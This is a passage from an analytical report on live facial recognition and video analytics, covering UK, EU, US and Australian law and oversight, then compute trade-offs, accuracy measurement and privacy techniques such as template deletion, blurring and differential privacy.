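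The ruling therefore establishes only that the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024 is clear enough to count as law. Another force can copy the policy's structure but cannot assume that its own version would survive a legal challenge, and the Metropolitan Police would still have to defend a particular deployment on its facts. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, but the judgment stands unless a higher court overturns it.

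### The government's proposals of November 2026

The Home Office consulted the public on a new legal framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It planned to reply within twelve weeks (*Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2025) but took almost nine months. It replied on 4 November in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), announcing that the government intends to legislate for "law enforcement and other public bodies". The framework would cover facial recognition, other biometrics and similar technologies, and the government plans to include it in a Police Reform Bill.

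| Question | Law in force | Government proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What gives police the power? | Common law and general statutes | Specific statutory powers and duties |
| When may they use it? | When necessary and proportionate, under each force's own policy | The same test in a specific law, with a rule that use must be "intelligence led" |
| Who checks for bias? | Each force, under its equality duty | Rigorous independent testing of every product |
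| Who oversees them? | Several regulators with overlapping roles | One independent body, able to seek a court injunction |
| What about shops? | General data-protection law | A separate statutory code |

Two of these proposals are weaker than they appear. Ministers describe the new body as a watchdog that could stop a force from using the technology, but it could do so only "in extreme cases" and by persuading a judge to grant an injunction. The rule on intelligence would limit use to times when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". With about 17,000 people on London's watchlist, officers could believe that of almost any busy street. The Metropolitan Police's third use case is already stricter, because it requires intelligence that a person is likely to be there.

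William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, an independent official who reviews police use of both technologies, welcomed the plan. He had called for a "meaningful regulatory regime" in February in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026). In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he approved of the compliance powers, the extension beyond the police and the promise of a single regulator. He also listed seven things the government had not explained, including which safeguards Parliament would write into the Act and which it would leave to a code of practice, how to measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a given use works, and whether the new body would have enough money.

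Whether a rule is in the Act or the code matters most to an operator planning several years ahead. Changing an Act takes a vote in Parliament, while ministers can usually revise a code with much less scrutiny. Webster had also seen police forces work in different ways during recent deployments, which a binding code could correct. As of 17 November, the bill had still not gone before Parliament, so a force that deploys cameras now has to satisfy the older rules.

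### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans the police by default from using real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, but allows exceptions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties since 2 August 2025.

Police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

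- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of sixteen listed types of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Police can rely on the exceptions only after their member state passes a law allowing it, and a state may permit fewer uses than the Act or none. The force must then assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Before each use it needs permission from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must limit the place, the period and the people sought. In urgent cases police can start without permission, but they must apply for it within 24 hours.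 If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete all data and results. They must also report each use to the national data-protection and market-surveillance authorities.

A London-style deployment would be hard to fit into this scheme. A crime hotspot is not a permitted reason for use under the Act, many offences that put people on a British watchlist are not among the sixteen, and approval would have to come from outside the police force. The ban also has gaps. It covers only live identification, so police can still search recorded footage under less strict rules. It applies only to law enforcement, which the Act defines by reference to crime, so an administrative search for people who have overstayed a visa might fall under general data-protection law instead. It also does not cover the French cameras that detect abandoned bags or intruders, because they do not identify people.

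### The United States and Western Australia

The United States has no general federal law on police use of live facial recognition, and the rules vary by state and city. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2019. Washington State allows real-time identification, but in most cases only with a warrant or in an emergency. Many other places have no specific rule.

New Orleans police worked around a city ordinance that limited their use of facial recognition. The 2022 ordinance let officers use it to look for particular suspects in violent crimes, but barred them from using it for general surveillance. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that officers had for about two years been receiving live alerts on their phones from software run by Project NOLA, a private non-profit that also ran the watchlist and more than 200 facial recognition cameras around the city.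 The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April, pending a review of whether they complied with the ordinance.

A law that governs only the systems police buy or operate may not cover this arrangement at all. People walking past the cameras faced the same search no matter who owned the equipment, but no public official had approved the watchlist or the camera locations. The law therefore has to cover receiving alerts as well as generating them. The British proposal to regulate public bodies and businesses together may help, depending on how its two codes treat data that one group passes to the other.

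In Western Australia, the police run the trial of live facial recognition themselves, and the state's privacy watchdog criticised the consultation. When a force consults late or narrowly, it misses the chance to change the watchlist or the sites in response to objections, and the trial's arrest figures then become the main argument for continuing.

A University of Birmingham study of police trials describes how police in Berlin and Nice searched for volunteers, while police in London and South Wales searched for people who were really wanted and arrested some of them. The London and South Wales trials were therefore also police operations. This made the setting more realistic, but it exposed members of the public to the errors of a system that nobody had yet shown to work. A force that calls a deployment a trial should be able to state what question the trial will answer and what result would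 lead the force to stop.

### How permitted uses widen

Immigration Enforcement greatly widened its permitted uses of facial recognition in a year. The first version of its policy, in October 2025, covered a "time-limited" proof of concept at one port, according to the *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document*. By February 2026, the second version covered a "port or ports" and two groups of people: those returning in breach of a deportation order and those wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that version 2.3 added administrative immigration work in October 2026, so overstaying can now lead to a search even where nobody is pursuing a prosecution.

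In November the plans moved away from the ports, and the Home Office was considering live facial recognition at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). In the opinion article *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, Harkness (2026) reports that the cameras would look for visa overstayers and people due for removal as well as people trying to return. Harkness also reports that the Holyhead trial led to three arrests in nine days, which is weak evidence for a national programme.

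The change also affects how reliable the watchlist is. A warrant or a deportation order is a formal document that somebody has checked, whereas an overstayer's status comes from a casework database. The3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, cites earlier mistakes in electronic visas and warns that database errors could lead officers to stop people who are in the country legally. The Dispute Index notes that the Home Office's written policy forbids action based on an alert alone and requires a human decision. But an officer who compares two pictures can only confirm that the face matches, so an error in the database can still lead to a wrongful stop.

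Police uses have widened too. In May 2026 British police used live facial recognition at a protest, as they had at the Cardiff arms fair in 2018. The High Court had upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy a month earlier, partly because it requires officers to consider whether cameras will deter people from demonstrating. That safeguard depends on the same organisation that polices the demonstration, and its records do not include people who stay at home.

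According to the Home Office, police used the cameras at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or notification rules. The other 79 stops did not lead to an arrest for a breach. Supervising people on the register is a legitimate police task, but the operation used a tool for finding wanted people to check on people who were not necessarily wanted. The cameras are also staying in place for longer. After the Croydon pilot, the Metropolitan Police announced that it would install static cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026.

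### Flexible powers or a closed list

Police leaders want rules that leave room for such changes. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Mark Rowley, warned that policing "will fail" if officers may not use technology to keep up with criminals. The force recorded 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, for offences that included rape. Supporters argue that legislators cannot predict which threats or tools will matter in five years, and that an officer limited to the uses listed in a statute will sometimes leave a dangerous person at large. The High Court gave this view some support when it found that specialist judgment protects against rigidity as well as arbitrariness.

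Critics want Parliament to define the permitted uses. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the human rights group's response to the Home Office consultation, proposes a model based on the EU's Act, in which legislation would set out a short list of legitimate purposes and the most intrusive uses would need independent authorisation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* goes further and would prohibit facial recognition in most cases. Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that police and businesses adopted the technology without any specific legislation, and the group wants the Metropolitan Police to stop deployments until Parliament has acted. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups also sent the Home Office a joint letter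 in June setting out the protections they regard as the minimum.

Some proposals fall between these positions. Gikay (2026), in a submission from Brunel University, suggests that when police search databases not built for law enforcement, such as those of passport photographs, the level of authorisation they need should depend on the risk. A single independent body would set standards and handle complaints.

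A closed list would still allow uses of the technology to change. France has widened its Olympic trial, but each change needed a new law that members of parliament could debate and amend. By contrast, Immigration Enforcement moved from one port to administrative searches by issuing new versions of its own document. The police argument is strongest for decisions about place and time, which depend on fresh information and which no legislature could make well. It is much weaker for adding a new purpose or class of people, because that is seldom urgent. The EU's 24-hour rule shows that a law can allow for emergencies and still require outside approval.

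### What auditors can check

Whichever model Parliament chooses, someone must use the deployment record to compare what the operator promised with what it did. Under Immigration Enforcement's policy, the record contains the location, dates and times, the reasons for the deployment and the watchlist, the legal basis, the make-up of the watchlist, the authorising officer, the statistics and the outcomes. An auditor can start with a sample of deployments and check whether the authorising officer signed before the cameras went on, whether the cameras stood where the authorisation allowed, and whether the signs were up.

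The watchlist deserves the closest look. An auditor can pick fifty entries at random and ask for the warrant, order or offence that justified each one on that day. Two lists of identical size, like those in the Thompson case, suggest that staff copied an old list instead of making a new selection. The court could not investigate this because it was reviewing the policy, but an auditor can check in minutes by comparing the two files. The auditor should also be able to tell from system logs whether the software deleted the templates of people who did not match.

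The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law in the UK, has audited Essex Police's use of facial recognition. The audit revealed that the force had paused its live deployments after tests raised concerns about bias. Paperwork won't show whether software treats groups unequally, even if the authority is signed, the assessment complete and the watchlist in order. The auditor has to ask for test results for the software version and threshold now in use, and check who did the testing. In the Bridges case, South Wales Police failed to meet its duty to check its software for bias.

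Auditors also need access to past policies. Harkness found that Home Office papers on immigration use had disappeared from the government's website by 5 November 2026, a day after the press reported on them. Someone whom officers stopped in October could then no longer read the rules that had applied to the stop. An operator should keep every version of its policy, with the dates it was in force, and publish old versions alongside the current one. The auditor should also ask for a list of every outside organisation that sends the force alerts or receives its images, because inspecting only police equipment would have found nothing in New Orleans.

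## Dividing the work between camera, edge computer and cloud

An operator needs enough network capacity and computing power to analyse every feed in time. Few can afford to run the best available model on every frame. *RedunCut* (Sela, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of more than $1,000 a month for a single stream at 30 frames a second. Engineers therefore give up some accuracy to save money, and the operator ought to know how much accuracy is lost and on which targets.

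### Bandwidth, processing and delay

According to *TrafficFab* (Arya, Naman and colleagues, 2026), sending all the video from Bangalore's more than 5,000 safety cameras to one place would mean moving tens of gigabits a second. The paper's test network instead detects and tracks vehicles near the cameras and sends on only counts and track numbers. It handled about 400 streams at once, although these were low-resolution recordings that small computers replayed as if live.

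Processing capacity depends on how long a chip needs for each frame. Chandrashekar and Sajjanar (2025), in *Real-Time, Low-Latency Surveillance*, measured 39 to 52 milliseconds for small detectors on two cheap boards, a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. Ghasemi, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Video Analytics for Urban Safety*, measured 4 to 11 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, depending on model size. They also found that decoding the compressed video took about 20 milliseconds a frame in software, compared with less than 1.5 milliseconds on the chip's decoding circuits. Slow decoding can therefore make a system fall behind even if its detector is fast.

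Delay is the time from the event to the alert, including encoding in the camera, transmission across the network, decoding and detection. A shortage of network capacity or computing power soon adds to the delay, because frames that arrive faster than the system can send or process them join a queue, which grows until the system drops some.

Engineers can adjust five settings to save resources, each at some cost in accuracy:

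- Resolution: halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, but a face 60 pixels wide shrinks to 30.
- Frame rate: fewer frames need less computing, but brief events may fall between them.
- Compression: heavier compression saves bandwidth but no detection time, and it smears the fine detail that face and plate matching need.
- Model size: a small model runs faster and tends to miss small or partly hidden objects.
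- Selection: a small model can check every frame and pass only some of them to a larger one.

### An illustrative network of 200 cameras

Suppose a city has 200 cameras, each sending 4 megabits a second. Together they send 800 megabits a second, which fits on a gigabit fibre link with little to spare. At 25 frames a second each, they produce 5,000 frames a second. A processor that takes 12 milliseconds a frame handles about 83 frames a second, so the city needs 60 processors, with no allowance for breakdowns or uneven loads. If it used cheap boards as slow as those Chandrashekar and Sajjanar tested, it would need about 190 to 260, or roughly one per camera.

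Hu and colleagues distinguish between edge computers dedicated to one camera and those that many cameras share. A dedicated board is simple, and when it fails the operator loses only one view. But somebody has to install and maintain every board, and a board processing video of an empty street cannot take on work from one processing video of a crowd. A shared server can shift capacity to the busy camera, but if it fails, the operator may lose dozens of views at once.

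If the city analyses only 2 frames a second from each camera, the load falls to 400 frames a second and 5 processors are enough. Bandwidth falls only if the camera, or a computer beside it, drops the other frames before sending. Even then it falls proportionally less than the number of frames, because compressed video mostly stores the changes from one frame to the next, and frames half a second apart differ more than consecutive frames in the full stream. Because frames are stored this way, a server that receives the full stream usually has to decode nearly all of it to recover the two frames a second it analyses.

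### What sampling does to missed detections

A person walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses a 5-metre zone in about 3.6 seconds. The full stream contains about 89 frames of that person and the sampled stream about 7. If the detector has the same chance, *p*, of finding the person in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of missing the person in all *n* frames is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Many systems wait for several detections before raising an alert, which suppresses mistakes that last a single frame. The table gives the share of people missed when an alert requires one detection and when it requires three.

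| Chance of detection per frame | Detections needed | Missed with 89 frames | Missed with 7 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Almost none | 0.8% |
| 50% | 3 | Almost none | 23% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.01% | 48% |
| 10% | 3 | 0.5% | 97% |

Sampling frames causes few missed targets when the target is easy to detect and the rule requires few detections, but many otherwise. An operator who cuts the frame rate but still requires three detections may miss a quarter of the people whom the detector finds half the time.

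Frames in real video are not independent, however. At 25 frames a second the walker moves less than 6 centimetres between frames, so a pillar that hides a face in one frame probably hides it in the next. The 89 frames therefore offer far fewer than 89 separate chances, and the table overstates the loss from sampling. Sampling does lose detections when a face is visible only briefly. If a man looks up from his phone for a fifth of a second, the full stream has about five frames of his face, while a stream sampled every half-second has a 40 per cent chance of catching one. A cyclist at 5 metres a second crosses the zone in two sampled frames. Sampling also makes tracking harder, because a walker moves 70 centimetres between samples, and in a crowd someone else may by then be standing in the expected spot.

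A lower frame rate also affects live facial recognition software that keeps the highest match score from each appearance. With fewer frames to score, the highest score tends to be lower, so both correct and false alerts become rarer at an unchanged threshold. An operator who changes the frame rate has to measure TPIR and FPIR again.

### Sending selected frames to a larger model

Sampling at fixed intervals uses as much computing on an empty street as on a busy one. A system can instead compare each frame with the last one it processed and skip it if few pixels have changed. *Real-time Video Analytics*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, uses this method along with quick checks for blur and poor light. Chandrashekar and Sajjanar rank frames by entropy, a measure of how varied a picture's brightness values are, and by how much the entropy has changed since the previous frame. Without this step,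 their system processed 18.2 per cent fewer frames a second. But entropy doesn't depend on where the bright and dark pixels are, so a person who walks from one side of a plain wall to the other barely changes it. Comparing the frames pixel by pixel would reveal the movement.

A cascade uses a small model to filter frames for a larger one. *DAT* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-accident system in which a small detector checks every frame and calls a vision-language model only when its confidence passes a threshold. On 1,520 accident videos, the larger model examined 13.71 per cent of the frames, and the system uploaded at least 95.72 per cent less data than rival designs. The system sends a short text alert first and adds pictures when bandwidth allows, which cut alert delay by up to 87.9 per cent on a badly congested network. Every video contained an accident, so on an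 ordinary road the larger model might examine a smaller share of frames, or a larger one if headlights and rain keep triggering the small detector.

As with the skeleton filter for fights, the larger model never receives the clips that the small model rejects, so any accidents in them are missed. If the small model passes on 90 per cent of accidents and the larger one recognises 95 per cent of those, the system finds 85.5 per cent of all accidents, and even a perfect larger model could not raise that above 90 per cent. *MemoVAD* (2026) describes a filter that sends the cloud model only clips that are unfamiliar and on which the edge model is uncertain. This helps with doubtful cases but not with events that the edge model confidently classifies as normal. An operator can estimate how many events are missed by having a person check a random sample of rejected clips.

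### From Bellevue to RedunCut

Choosing settings by measurement goes back at least to the traffic counters that Microsoft began running in Bellevue, Washington, and Cambridge, England, in December 2016. In their 2017 account, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues describe a "resource-accuracy profile", which lists the possible settings, the computing power each needs and the accuracy it achieves. For one object tracker, they tried 300 combinations of settings and compared the results with labels from paid online workers. A scheduler then gave computing power to whichever task would gain the most accuracy from it.

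The profile for a number-plate reader took 20 days of processor time to produce, although a later method that skipped unpromising combinations of settings cut such work to less than a third. Profiles also differed from camera to camera, because a plate reader can tolerate low resolution only if the camera is zoomed in. A profile describes only the footage used to measure it, so the best setting at noon may be a poor one at night. Chameleon, a 2018 system by some of the same researchers, therefore repeated the measurements while the cameras ran.

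RedunCut aims to reduce the computation needed for those repeated measurements. It has several models of different sizes and divides the video into segments, typically two seconds long. Accuracy is measured by MOTA, a score that falls with every missed object, false detection and mixed-up identity. A small model is often good enough. In one set of road videos, a model that scored 27 on average still beat a target of 33.9 in 31.7 per cent of segments. It is hard to recognise those segments without running every model on them.

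For each segment, RedunCut tries out models one at a time on a few frames. Before each trial it compares the known cost with the expected saving, which it estimates from past footage. Sela and colleagues give an example with a small, a medium and a large model that cost 30, 55 and 100 units to run on a segment. Without a trial, only the large one is reliable enough, so the cost is 100. A trial of the large model costs 10 and shows how busy the scene is. In past footage the small model would then have been sufficient for 20 per cent of segments, the medium one for 50 per cent, and the large one was necessary for the other 30 per cent. The expected cost is

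0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 55 + 0.3 × 100 = 63.5

and the trial adds 10, for a total of 73.5. That is less than 100, so the trial is worthwhile. If the system has already tried the medium model and found it adequate, at a cost of 55, the same trial would normally waste money. It becomes worthwhile again if the medium model's output resembles that from past scenes that were mostly easy, because the expected total then drops to 45.9.

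When another trial is unlikely to be worth the computation it requires, RedunCut finds the past segments with the most similar trial results and predicts each model's accuracy from its performance on them. It then picks the model with the best balance of computation and predicted accuracy. If fewer than ten past segments match, it stops sampling and relies on the results for which it has enough data. Each segment has a default model from the start, so a slow decision does not delay the video.

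On surveillance footage, RedunCut needed 42 to 76 per cent less computing than Chameleon's sampling method for the same measured accuracy. On road videos, it saved 14 to 62 per cent. These figures count arithmetic operations, so an operator's bill might fall by less. The surveillance test used only eight videos, none longer than five minutes. On road videos with low accuracy targets, at least 90 per cent of the saving came from always using the model that was best on average. An operator with modest accuracy requirements could get most of the benefit by comparing models carefully once before installation, at least until data drift makes that comparison out of date.

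*ASTRA* (Ghasemi, Kostic and colleagues, 2026) adjusts resolution and frame rate instead of model size. Once a minute, the system spends four to seven seconds trying some of 12 combinations on live video and compares the detections from each with those from the highest resolution and frame rate. In tests with up to eight simulated cameras, it met its accuracy target more than 90 per cent of the time, using about 2 per cent of the graphics chips' capacity per camera. A version that needed less computation relied on the detector's confidence scores, and it missed the target about 75 per cent of the time with two cameras and 90 per cent with eight. Sela and colleagues likewise found that confidence and similar statistics often correlated only weakly with accuracy. A vendor's promise that a system "adapts automatically" therefore gives little assurance of accuracy if the system adapts to confidence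 alone.

*R2E-VID* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also lets the system choose between edge and cloud for each segment. It reports a 35 to 60 per cent lower "cost", a measure that combines delay with energy use, so the figure is not comparable with RedunCut's.

### PAVE, a warning system for pedestrians

PAVE divides its work between an edge server and people's phones. It warns pedestrians when a vehicle is heading for the part of the road where they are standing. Its developers at Columbia University tested it at a busy junction in Manhattan.

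The server first analyses the whole picture at low resolution, which is enough to find vehicles. It projects each vehicle's path one and two seconds ahead with a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating position and speed from noisy measurements. If a path ends in one of 12 zones drawn around the crossings, the server cuts that area out of the original picture and looks for pedestrians there. If it finds any, it sends the zone's coordinates to every phone with the app. Each phone works out its own position from short-range radio beacons, without ever sending it to the server, and sounds an alarm if its owner is in the zone or walking into it.

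Cropping the image before detection preserves detail with little extra processing. The camera's picture is 3,840 pixels wide, but the detector accepts images 640 pixels wide, so shrinking the full picture reduces a pedestrian 120 pixels tall to 20. A crop 1,280 pixels wide shrinks only by half, leaving the same pedestrian 60 pixels tall. Cropping raised the average precision of pedestrian detection by about half and added a tenth of a millisecond of processing time.

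The camera took at least 700 milliseconds, while the server took less than 15 milliseconds a frame even with the largest detector. In 24 trials on a rainy day, the warning came 0.2 to 0.94 seconds before the vehicle, or about 0.6 seconds on average. The paper's summary gives about 0.9 seconds, which is close to the best result. Pedestrians need one to two seconds to react, so none of the trials gave enough warning. Ghasemi and colleagues expect that faster cameras would give pedestrians enough time, and adding 0.7 seconds would raise the average to about 1.3. For a system like this, replacing the camera would save far more time than moving the server closer.

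The trials tested only timing. A tester stood safely on the pavement with a phone programmed to act as if it were in the danger zone. In a separate test on a 10-metre square, the phone's estimate of its position was off by 27 centimetres on average.

The two cameras found 63 and 76 per cent of pedestrians on their own and 81 per cent together. For vehicles, combining the cameras raised the share found to 85 per cent, but precision was 62 per cent, compared with 74 for the better camera. The filter predicted the direction of turning vehicles correctly 82 per cent of the time one second ahead, but only 39 per cent of the time two seconds ahead. The developers report that 98 to 99 per cent of danger zones were correctly activated, but they measured this on the same 94-minute recording they had used to tune the filter.

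### Accuracy measured against another model

The PAVE team compared vehicle paths with a recording that people had labelled by hand. Hand labelling is slow, so many researchers instead run a large model on the footage and treat its output as the truth. Sela and colleagues did this for their surveillance videos, which had no human labels. ASTRA uses the output of its golden configuration in the same way during live operation, when nobody could label frames fast enough. An "accuracy" of 95 per cent in such a test means that the system being tested agreed with a more compute-intensive one 95 per cent of the time.

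Suppose 100 people cross a square and the large model finds 80 of them. The small model finds 76 of those 80 and nobody else. Measured against the large model's detections, it scores 95 per cent, but it found only 76 per cent of the people. The 20 people both models missed, perhaps because they were in shadow or partly hidden, do not affect the score. If the small model had found one of them, the test would have counted that as a false detection.

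Large models make many such errors. *BMD-45* (2026) presents a collection of traffic-camera images and tests seven detectors tuned on pictures that experts had labelled. The best scored 70.3 out of 100 against the experts' labels, on a measure that also penalises badly drawn boxes. *Feasibility of Indoor Frame-Wise Lidar Semantic Segmentation* (2026) measures how such errors affect scores, using laser scans of rooms instead of video. One model scored 56.5 per cent against machine-made labels and 35.8 per cent against human ones.

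Agreement is still a reasonable measure of whether a less demanding setting changes the results. If the detector finds the same people at half the resolution, the operator loses nothing by halving it. The laser study also found that machine-made labels gave a fair idea of the model's general performance. But even the ranking of systems can depend on the labels. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports that one detector's score on a set of driving images fell from 78 to 22 per cent under stricter labels that marked more objects. Models trained on machine-made labels scored lower than the others on the original labels but higher on the stricter ones.

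Human labels also have weaknesses. Microsoft's traffic counts were more than 95 per cent accurate when checked against labels from online workers, but a count can be right even if the software misses ten cars and counts ten others twice. For vaguer targets, people may disagree about the correct label. In *OmniEye* (2026), two annotators sorted the same clips from police body-worn cameras into four categories and chose the same one only 43 per cent of the time. A buyer should therefore ask who or what labelled the test footage. It is also worth having two people label a few hundred day and night frames from the operator's own cameras, then comparing the software's output with each person's labels.

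## Limiting what is collected, kept and reused

Processing video near the camera keeps most of it off the network, but the volume of data leaving the site is a poor guide to how much that data reveals. Vendors nonetheless often present the reduction as a privacy protection. A camera recording at 5 megabits a second produces about 54 gigabytes of video a day. A log of 20,000 number plates passing the same camera, with a time and place for each, takes up about 2 megabytes but is much more useful for tracing one driver's movements.

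### What leaves the edge computer

Raw video can stay on the edge computer, and so can the templates of people who set off no alert. Depending on the design, the computer may still send out:

- alerts, usually with a picture or a short clip
- face templates, if a central server does the matching
- plate reads, with the time and place of each
- movement records, which link sightings of the same person or vehicle

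A movement record can be revealing even without a name. *Understanding Policy and Technical Aspects of AI-enabled Smart Video Surveillance* (Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues) describes an earlier system that destroys its images after processing and tracks people between cameras using an abstract description of their features instead of facial recognition. The operator learns that the same person passed cameras 4, 9 and 12, but not who it was. If that person then gets into a car whose plate the system reads, the operator can link the whole route to a name.

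Local storage also needs limits. Sethupathy and colleagues built a fight detector that sends no raw video off the device, but it saves a clip, a thumbnail and a text summary for each dangerous event, and it has a separate folder for raw recordings. Whoever runs the system still has to decide when to delete these files.

### Deleting templates at once

According to Biometric Update's *UK rolls out more live facial recognition* (2025), a reporter asked the British minister Yvette Cooper whether scanning 1.6 million faces in South Wales for 15 arrests was proportionate. She replied that the deployments were targeted and that the system deletes non-matching images within 0.2 seconds.

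Deleting a face template quickly prevents anyone from leaking or searching it later, but by then the software has already compared the face with every entry on the watchlist, and a higher score would have brought an officer over. OIC WA (2026), Western Australia's privacy regulator, holds that keeping such data even very briefly is still collection and carries legal obligations. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, record that the Metropolitan Police's policy also tells authorising officers to assume that the right to private life applies whenever someone passes the cameras. The disagreement is over how much weight a brief scan deserves. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal regarded automatic deletion as "crucial" to the system's legality, but considered the effect on a passer-by negligible.

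Police can also recreate a deleted template if they still have the video. Footage from London's facial recognition cameras may stay on file for up to 31 days, and the Metropolitan Police already use CCTV pictures in retrospective searches. Holgate and Farbey note that the National Physical Laboratory tested the force's software on recorded footage from real deployments. British Transport Police (2026) describe such footage as "not biometric data", but this stops being true once somebody runs facial recognition on it. To prevent a deleted template from being recreated, a force has to delete the footage too or forbid face searches of it.

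If an operator deletes all its recordings, it cannot test a new software version on the same crowd to check whether the software treats groups equally. British Transport Police therefore allow themselves to keep footage beyond 31 days for an approved testing programme, provided that a data protection impact assessment covers it and the force informs the people affected.

### Blurring people who are not on the watchlist

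The Metropolitan Police's system blurs the faces of people who have not set off an alert, and Western Australia's pixelates them. This stops an operator from recognising a neighbour or following somebody out of curiosity. It does not limit the software, which has to analyse each face unobscured to determine whether to obscure it.

Blurring depends on detection too, so software that misses a face turned to one side may leave it visible. Even when a face is blurred, clothing and companions can reveal who the person is. The operator also loses information that could be useful, such as whether someone in the crowd looks frightened.

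A buyer should ask whether the system blurs people in the recording itself or only on screen. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues describe a masking feature from the video company Milestone that lets the user choose how strongly to blur people but leaves the original video accessible. Blurring the video before any of it is saved protects people better, but it leaves the police without a clear image of a passer-by who turns out to be a witness or a victim.

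### Keeping only skeletons

Replacing people with moving skeletons removes their faces from the data that a classifier analyses, but it also removes knives, bicycles, smoke and most other clues to what is happening. In 2023, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues described choosing body poses over pixels for a system that uses existing cameras in places such as car parks. They reported that this choice lowered accuracy from 97.48 to 73.72 per cent for detecting anomalies and from 96 to 83.07 per cent for recognising actions. If these scores are simple shares of correct answers, errors rose about tenfold for anomalies and fourfold for actions.

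Skeleton classifiers have improved since, but it is unclear how much accuracy an operator still loses by discarding the pixels. Sethupathy and colleagues list one that recognises 93.1 per cent of clips in a test with 60 actions and 90.3 per cent in a test with 120. InternVideo2, a model that analyses the full picture, scores 92.1 per cent on a different collection of videos. The difference between these scores does not measure the loss, because they come from different clips and the skeleton clips are staged. To measure it, a buyer needs results from both methods on the same clips, preferably from the buyer's own cameras.

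The label "skeleton-only" may also apply to only part of a system. In Sethupathy and colleagues' demonstrator, the skeleton classifier receives only joint positions, but the dashboard draws the joints on top of the ordinary live video, so the operator still sees everyone. The operator can also switch to the vision-language model, which analyses the full picture, without restarting the program. A system that also protected people's privacy from the operator would discard the pixels after extracting the joints and display only stick figures, but this would make alerts harder for staff to check.

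### Encryption and trusted hardware

British Transport Police carry watchlist images to the facial recognition system on an encrypted USB stick, encrypt its network connections and wipe the system after each deployment. These measures protect the watchlist if someone steals the stick or intercepts the connection. They do little to prevent misuse by the force itself, because the system has to decrypt the images to use them and authorised staff can operate it. The force relies on access controls and a log of users' actions to guard against such misuse, and it should also log any remote session in which the software company NEC or another support firm fixes a fault.

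Trusted hardware can help auditors check what software a camera is running. Some processors have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's administrator. The processor can produce a signed fingerprint of the program running there. If an independent examiner has approved a version that deletes non-matching templates, an auditor can compare fingerprints to confirm that the camera is running that version.

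This slows the system somewhat and uses some memory, and every update has to be examined again. Researchers have also broken into several such environments by exploiting design flaws or measuring their power use and timing. The fingerprint identifies only the program inside the sealed area, so a second program could still copy the video before it gets there. British Transport Police do not list this kind of check among their security measures, and a buyer who wants it will probably have to write it into the specification.

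### Counting people with Privid

Operators who need only totals, such as the number of people crossing a square, can use differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to each published total to hide any one person's contribution. Privid, a 2022 system that Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues discuss, applies differential privacy to video.

It is hard to work out one person's contribution to a count if the software might miss that person. Privid instead protects anyone who stays in view no longer than a set limit. It cuts the video into short chunks, runs the counting program on each chunk separately and caps the number that each chunk can return. One visit can then affect only the few chunks in which the person appears, each by no more than the cap.

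Suppose a visit lasts at most 30 seconds, each chunk lasts 10 seconds and each chunk can return a count from 0 to 5. A 30-second visit can overlap four chunks, so it can change the total by at most

4 × 5 = 20

One visit would change the total by about one if the program counted correctly, but the guarantee also has to hold if the program is faulty or malicious. The system draws its noise from a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero, with a scale of 20 ÷ ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection. When ε is 1, one visit can change the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most 2.7, and the noise stays within about 60 of zero 95 per cent of the time. An error of 60 is only 1 per cent of a daily total of 6,000 people, but it could be as large as the count for a quarter of an hour in which 60 people cross the square.

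The cap also causes errors, because a chunk with eight people in it can report only five. Protecting someone who crosses the square four times a day takes four times as much noise as protecting someone who crosses it once. A person who sits on a bench for an hour can appear in 361 chunks and change the total by up to 1,805, so Privid masks the parts of the picture where people linger. Privid also has to limit the number of questions, because someone who asked the same one a thousand times could average out the noise.

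Privid is therefore suited to planning footpaths or estimating daily crowds, but it cannot support alerts, which are meant to single out one person or event. It also protects only the published answers, so whoever holds the raw video can still count or identify people without any noise.

### Deletion rules in London and Western Australia

The Metropolitan Police's main rules come from its September 2024 policy, as Holgate and Farbey summarise it. The rule on alerts below comes from an older document, the force's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*. Western Australia's rules come from *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the WA Police Force's public web page about its trial.

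| Data | London | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Template with no alert | At once, automatically | At once, automatically |
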